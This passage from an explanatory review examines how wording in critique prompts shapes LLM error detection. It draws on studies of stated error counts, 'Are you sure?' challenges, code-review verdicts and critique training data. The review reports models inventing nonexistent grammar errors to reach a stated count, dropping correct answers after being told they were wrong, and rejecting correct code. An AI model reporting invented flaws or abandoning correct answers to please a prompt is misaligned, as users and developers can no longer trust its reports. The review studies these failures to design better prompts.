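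The omissions therefore varied widely in difficulty. The model missed 58% of them in every call and found the others in about 68% of calls on average. Five samples were more useful than one, but they mostly missed the same omissions. DeepSeek's automatic labeling has the same weakness. Park and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the five calls produced together, and extra calls can only add to that number if a single alarm is enough to reject a text.

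### How much detail to give

*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) offers some evidence that definitions help more than short labels. Its method collects a model's past mistakes, sorts them into types and adds warnings about them to the prompt. Shortening the warnings to one or two lines per type lowered performance by about two percentage points, the largest drop in the paper's ablation. This evidence is indirect because the prompts asked the model to solve problems rather than criticize solutions.

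In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) found that a much longer critique prompt helped some models and not others. They planted 177 errors in copies of 15 recent astrophysics papers, with at most four in each copy. They then compared a one-sentence prompt that asked for a referee report with a 978-line prompt that explained how to check citations, mathematics, numbers and general problems.

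Switching from the short prompt to the long one raised the share of planted errors found from 11.9% to 37.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 36.7% to 53.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, but barely changed it for GPT-5.5 (60.5% to 61.3%). A referee report normally discusses a paper's importance and presentation as well as its mistakes, so a model can write a good one without checking every equation. Gemini found only 2.4% of the mathematical errors with the short prompt and 45.2% with the long one. GPT-5.5 apparently checked such details without the long prompt's instructions.

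The long prompt differed from the short one in many ways, so the experiment can't show which instructions helped. Zubeldia and colleagues found false-positive rates below 10% for most of the systems they tested, though the rates varied with the prompt.

### Asking for a number of flaws

Some developers ask the critic to name a fixed number of flaws. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, had GPT-5 draft a plan for a software project, name exactly three inaccuracies or missed requirements, and revise the draft. They fixed the number to prevent a "vacuous non-critique" and to make it easy to check that the model had followed the instruction.

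GPT-5, which also acted as the judge, preferred the revision to the draft in all ten trials. An earlier method without a critique won 75 of 100 trials on the same task, and a method with that success rate would win ten in a row about 6% of the time. Freeman and colleagues tested only one task and did not compare asking for three flaws with asking for a different number or not specifying one. They also doubt whether the flaws were real, since the model may name three matters of style just to satisfy the request.

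A critique that names three separate flaws can't have a precision above one third if the draft has only one real flaw, or a recall above one half if the draft has six.

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested whether stating the number of errors in the prompt changes how many errors a model reports. Yang used 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English, each with between three and seven errors marked by a human annotator. The baseline prompt was "Does this text have any grammatical errors? If yes, list them." In other prompts, Yang stated that the passage contained exactly as many errors as the annotator had marked, two more, or two fewer. The table shows how far the average number of errors reported was above or below the annotator's count.

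| Model | No number stated | Two too few stated | Annotator's number stated | Two too many stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −1.7 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | −1.3 | +0.1 | +2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | −1.7 | 0.0 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −3.0 | −2.8 | −2.9 |

The high and low numbers differed by four. The number of errors reported changed by 3.3 to 3.7 for the GPT and Claude models, but by about 0.2 or less for the two Gemini models. The Gemini models also reported too few errors under every prompt, so they may have had a strong tendency to produce short lists.

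One passage shows how a model can invent errors when the prompt overstates how many there are. The annotator had marked four errors, including "theirselves". When given no number, GPT-4o reported only "theirselves". When told there were six errors, it reported "theirselves" and invented five others, four of them nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. It still missed the other three marked errors.

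Telling the models the correct number of errors made them look better than they were. Yang also had the models correct 83 of the passages. With the correct number in the prompt, a score that only compares the number of errors listed with the number present rose by 0.22 on average, while a score for the corrections rose by only 0.04. A model can get full marks on the first score by listing four nonexistent errors in a passage with four real ones.

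Yang also scored how well the errors each model described matched the annotator's, weighting precision more than recall. All six models scored higher when the prompt stated two errors too few than when it gave no number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved most, from 0.28 to 0.56. This fits the idea that a critic limited to a few flaws reports the ones it is most sure of. A developer mainly worried about invented flaws might therefore set a maximum, such as "at most three", which would still allow fewer. But Yang tested only exact numbers, and a maximum would leave out some of the flaws in a poor answer.

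The standard was one annotator's list, so some of the extra errors that models reported (seven per passage for GPT-5.4) may have been real mistakes that the annotator had not marked. The comparison between prompts is more reliable because every prompt was tested on the same passages and judged against the same marks.

### Implying that something is wrong

A critique request can imply that there is something to find even if it doesn't specify a number. In another prompt, Yang told the models that the text "contains grammatical errors" and asked them to find them all. Compared with the neutral question, this raised the average number of errors reported by about 0.6 for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other four models showed no clear change. Every passage did contain errors, so the test can't show how often this wording leads a model to report errors in a text that has none.

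In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) measured how prompts to reconsider affect correct answers. Models judged whether a short scenario justified a causal claim. In many scenarios, the claim is unjustified because a third factor, called a confounder, makes two things occur together. They then asked the model to reconsider, either with "Are you sure this is correct?" or with a critique. Some prompts also told the model that its answer was wrong.

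In the first run, in early 2026, asking "Are you sure?" led GPT-5.2 to abandon 4 of 20 correct answers and GPT-4 Turbo to abandon 1 of 20. Four other models kept all their correct answers. The same comparison lists rates of 8% and 0.5% for critiques, which a sample of 20 can't produce, so at least some of the figures must come from other samples.

A larger test in April separated the critique from the statement that the answer was wrong. In three of the conditions, GPT-4o wrote the critique after seeing only the scenario and the other model's reasoning, not the correct answer. The table gives the percentages of wrong answers corrected and right answers abandoned.

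| What the model received | GPT-4 Turbo: corrected | GPT-4 Turbo: abandoned | GPT-5.2: corrected | GPT-5.2: abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5 | 6.1 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| Told it was wrong, no critique | 81.8 | 30.6 | 84.5 | 30.0 |
| Told it was wrong, prewritten critique from the benchmark | 89.4 | 6.1 | 92.6 | 14.3 |
| Told it was wrong, GPT-4o's critique of its causal reasoning | 84.7 | 10.2 | 91.4 | 27.1 |
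| GPT-4o's critique of its causal reasoning only | 55.9 | 0.0 | 93.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o's critique without causal terms only | 34.5 | 0.0 | 92.1 | 0.0 |

The questions had only two possible answers, so a model that always switched would correct every wrong answer but also make every right answer wrong. Some of the gain from telling GPT-4 Turbo that it was wrong probably came from such switching. Criticizing its reasoning without telling it that it was wrong corrected fewer wrong answers but didn't make any right answers wrong.

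The net effect on accuracy depends on how many answers were right to begin with. GPT-4 Turbo had answered 1,190 of 1,360 questions correctly. These rates imply that if the developer told it every time that it was wrong, without a critique, it would correct about 139 wrong answers and abandon about 364 right ones, and its accuracy would fall from 87.5% to 71%. Its accuracy would rise to 89% with "Are you sure?" and to 94% with the critique of its causal reasoning alone.

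That last figure is uncertain because each rate of abandoned answers comes from only about 49 correct answers. Even with none of 49 abandoned, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, which would erase most of the gain. When Chang and Geng repeated the test with GPT-4 Turbo, the model again abandoned none of 49 correct answers after the critique and abandoned 4 after "Are you sure?", a difference that could be due to chance.

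The results for GPT-5.2 are harder to trust. Its error rate on the same questions was 3.7% in the first run and about 99% in April, perhaps because the provider had changed the model. Chang and Geng warn against comparing the two runs. At the April error rate, the model would have given fewer than 20 correct answers in that run, so some of the 49 correct answers used to measure abandonment must have come from elsewhere.

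The tone of the criticism had less effect. Each model answered 1,000 questions. When the criticism was authoritative instead of polite, GPT-3.5 got 16 fewer answers right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 7 fewer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 6 more right, and GPT-4o's total did not change.

These experiments test how a model responds to a challenge, which differs somewhat from how a critic reads an unfamiliar text. But the danger is similar whenever a prompt presumes that problems exist, as in the 2023 experiments on self-correction. Without an answer key to check against, a developer who tells the model that its answer contains an error will often be wrong.

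### Explanations and fixes

Asking for explanations and corrections can also imply that the work has a fault. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether solutions to more than 700 programming tasks met the requirements. Each task had a correct and a faulty solution. One prompt asked only for "Yes" or "No", a second also asked for a short explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was "No". The models misjudged more solutions when the prompt asked for more, and they often rejected correct code.

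The models had to give the verdict before explaining it, so a misleading explanation could not have caused the verdict, and the request itself must have influenced it. In the third prompt, "Yes" ends the task while "No" leads to two more steps, so a model may assume the developer expects "No".

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) describes the same tendency and proposes a two-phase prompt. The model first lists what the code has to do, including how it should handle unusual inputs. It then checks the code against each item and decides whether the code meets all "essential obligations". The list keeps the model focused on the requirements instead of style, and the paper reports that this reduces false rejections.

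Unlike a simple request for an explanation, the two-phase prompt has the model work out the standard before it looks for faults. This should also help the model find omissions, for the same reason that Park and colleagues' definitions do. Once the model has written that a summary must include who can still cross the bridge, it can look for that information. The list of requirements can introduce errors if the model adds one that nobody asked for.

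### What a useful critique contains

Corrections are still valuable for training. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 20,000 examples in which a model captioned a video, a trained person criticized the caption, and the model revised it. They used most of these examples to train Qwen3-VL-8B to write, judge and criticize captions.

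The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the human critiques in one of three ways before training. Suppose a caption says a man is wearing white, and the critique says he "is wearing black, not white". The inaccurate version says he is wearing blue, not white. The incomplete version leaves out a necessary correction. The unconstructive version says only that he isn't wearing white.

| Critiques used for training | Caption score | Correct choices between two captions | Critique score |
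|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with a second quality check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Human, without the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Made unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Made incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Made inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro with the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro without the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |

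The caption and critique scores measure how closely the wording matches a human-approved reference. The choice scores measure how often the model preferred the revised caption to the original, and guessing would be right half the time.

Each kind of damage made the trained model worse, and inaccuracy did the most harm. But the three changes were not equally large, because an inaccurate critique usually replaced a real flaw with an invented one. The model trained on inaccurate critiques scored only 0.4 points lower on captions than the one trained on incomplete critiques, which suggests that omitting the real flaw accounts for much of the loss. The invented flaws seem to have mattered more for choosing between captions.

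Critiques also score higher when they resemble the references. A model that never learned to suggest fixes will share fewer words with references that include them, even if it finds the same errors. The caption scores are better evidence that the fixes were useful.

Cen and colleagues show what a critique should contain, but not whether prompting a model for it works. Asking for accuracy can't make a critic accurate if it lacks the ability. Even though Gemini could see the video, its critiques trained a worse model than human critiques with the fixes removed did.

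### Features without a direct test

Developers often include worked examples in a critique prompt. Bai and colleagues did so in Constitutional AI but did not measure whether the examples changed how often the model invented flaws. A useful test would keep the instructions fixed and vary the share of examples that report no flaws. If every example reports a flaw, the model may learn to report one every time, even when there is none.

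Evidence for giving the critic a reference answer or source material is stronger, though still indirect. Zeng and colleagues' smaller agents learned less when their critic had no privileged information. In the peer-review experiment, a system that always retrieved and read the cited papers found 46.7% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. On machine-learning papers, it found 53.3%, slightly less than the best systems that were not required to retrieve anything. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models already knew the machine-learning literature better. The retrieval system also combined models from several companies, so retrieval may not explain all of its lead in astrophysics.

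CriticGPT attached every comment to a quotation from the answer, so its results can't show what effect the quotations had. A quotation lets a reader quickly see what the critic objects to, but it doesn't prove the objection is right. Omissions need a different rule because the answer has no words to quote, but the critic can quote the source passage that the answer left out.

The effect of telling a model that it may report no flaws also lacks a direct test. Cen and colleagues trained their model to answer "The caption is accurate and requires no edits" when a caption was correct, but they did not train a version without this sentence. Yang's neutral question allowed the model to find nothing, but every passage had errors. A direct test would use many error-free texts and vary only whether the prompt includes the sentence permitting an empty critique.

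### A critique prompt, line by line

The prompt below is for a short summary like the one of the council item, and is meant for a new conversation that doesn't name the author. "Tested" means an experiment varied the feature and measured its effect on what models reported, though not necessarily on summaries. "Indirectly supported" means the evidence comes from a related task or comparison. "Customary" means developers use the feature without a test that isolates it.

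| Line | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Below are a request, a source text and a summary." | Indirectly supported | Access to cited papers seemed to help in astrophysics, and agents learned more from a critic with reference information. |
| "First list what the request requires the summary to contain." | Tested on code | Listing the requirements first reduced false rejections. |
| "Then check for omissions (needed information that is missing), contradictions, and claims that the source does not support." | Tested on moral explanations | Definitions raised detection without more false alarms. |
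| "The summary may have no problems. If so, write 'No problems found.'" | Indirectly supported | Telling models that they were wrong made them abandon correct answers. |
| "Otherwise, list the problems you find." | Tested on grammar | The line states no number, because a stated number changed how many errors most models reported. |
| "Leave out matters of taste." | Indirectly supported | Trębacz observed that GPT-5's code reviews were more precise when the request was limited to serious bugs. |
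| "For each problem, quote the summary, or the source if something is missing." | Customary | Quotations make a critique easier to check, but their effect on accuracy is unknown. |
| In a second message: "Suggest a correction for each problem." | Indirectly supported | Critiques with fixes were better training data, but asking for a verdict, explanation and fix together increased misjudgments. |

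Asking for corrections in a second message is a compromise between the results of Cen and colleagues and those of Jin and Chen. The model chooses which problems to report before it receives the request for corrections. None of these studies tested this separation, and if a second message always follows, the critic could still learn to expect faults.

Checking the council summary against the source text should reveal the wrong month, and checking it against the list of requirements should reveal that it omits cyclists. But if the request is only for a summary of the closure dates, cyclists don't belong on the list, and a critic that mentions them is too strict.

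Even if there were strong evidence for each line of a prompt, the whole prompt might not work as well as the separate results suggest. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) tested a five-element prompt that helped a model dismiss false alarms from an automated scanner. With the full prompt, the model dismissed 47.6% of them. Removing one element lowered this to 23.8%, and removing a different one instead lowered it to 33.3%. When any one of the other three was removed, the model dismissed one more false alarm but also wrongly dismissed two to five real problems.

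When one of the first two elements was removed, the other partly made up for it. Removing one line at a time can therefore make a useful line look unnecessary. A developer who adopts the prompt above should test it on summaries with known flaws and on clean ones, then remove lines one at a time and in pairs.
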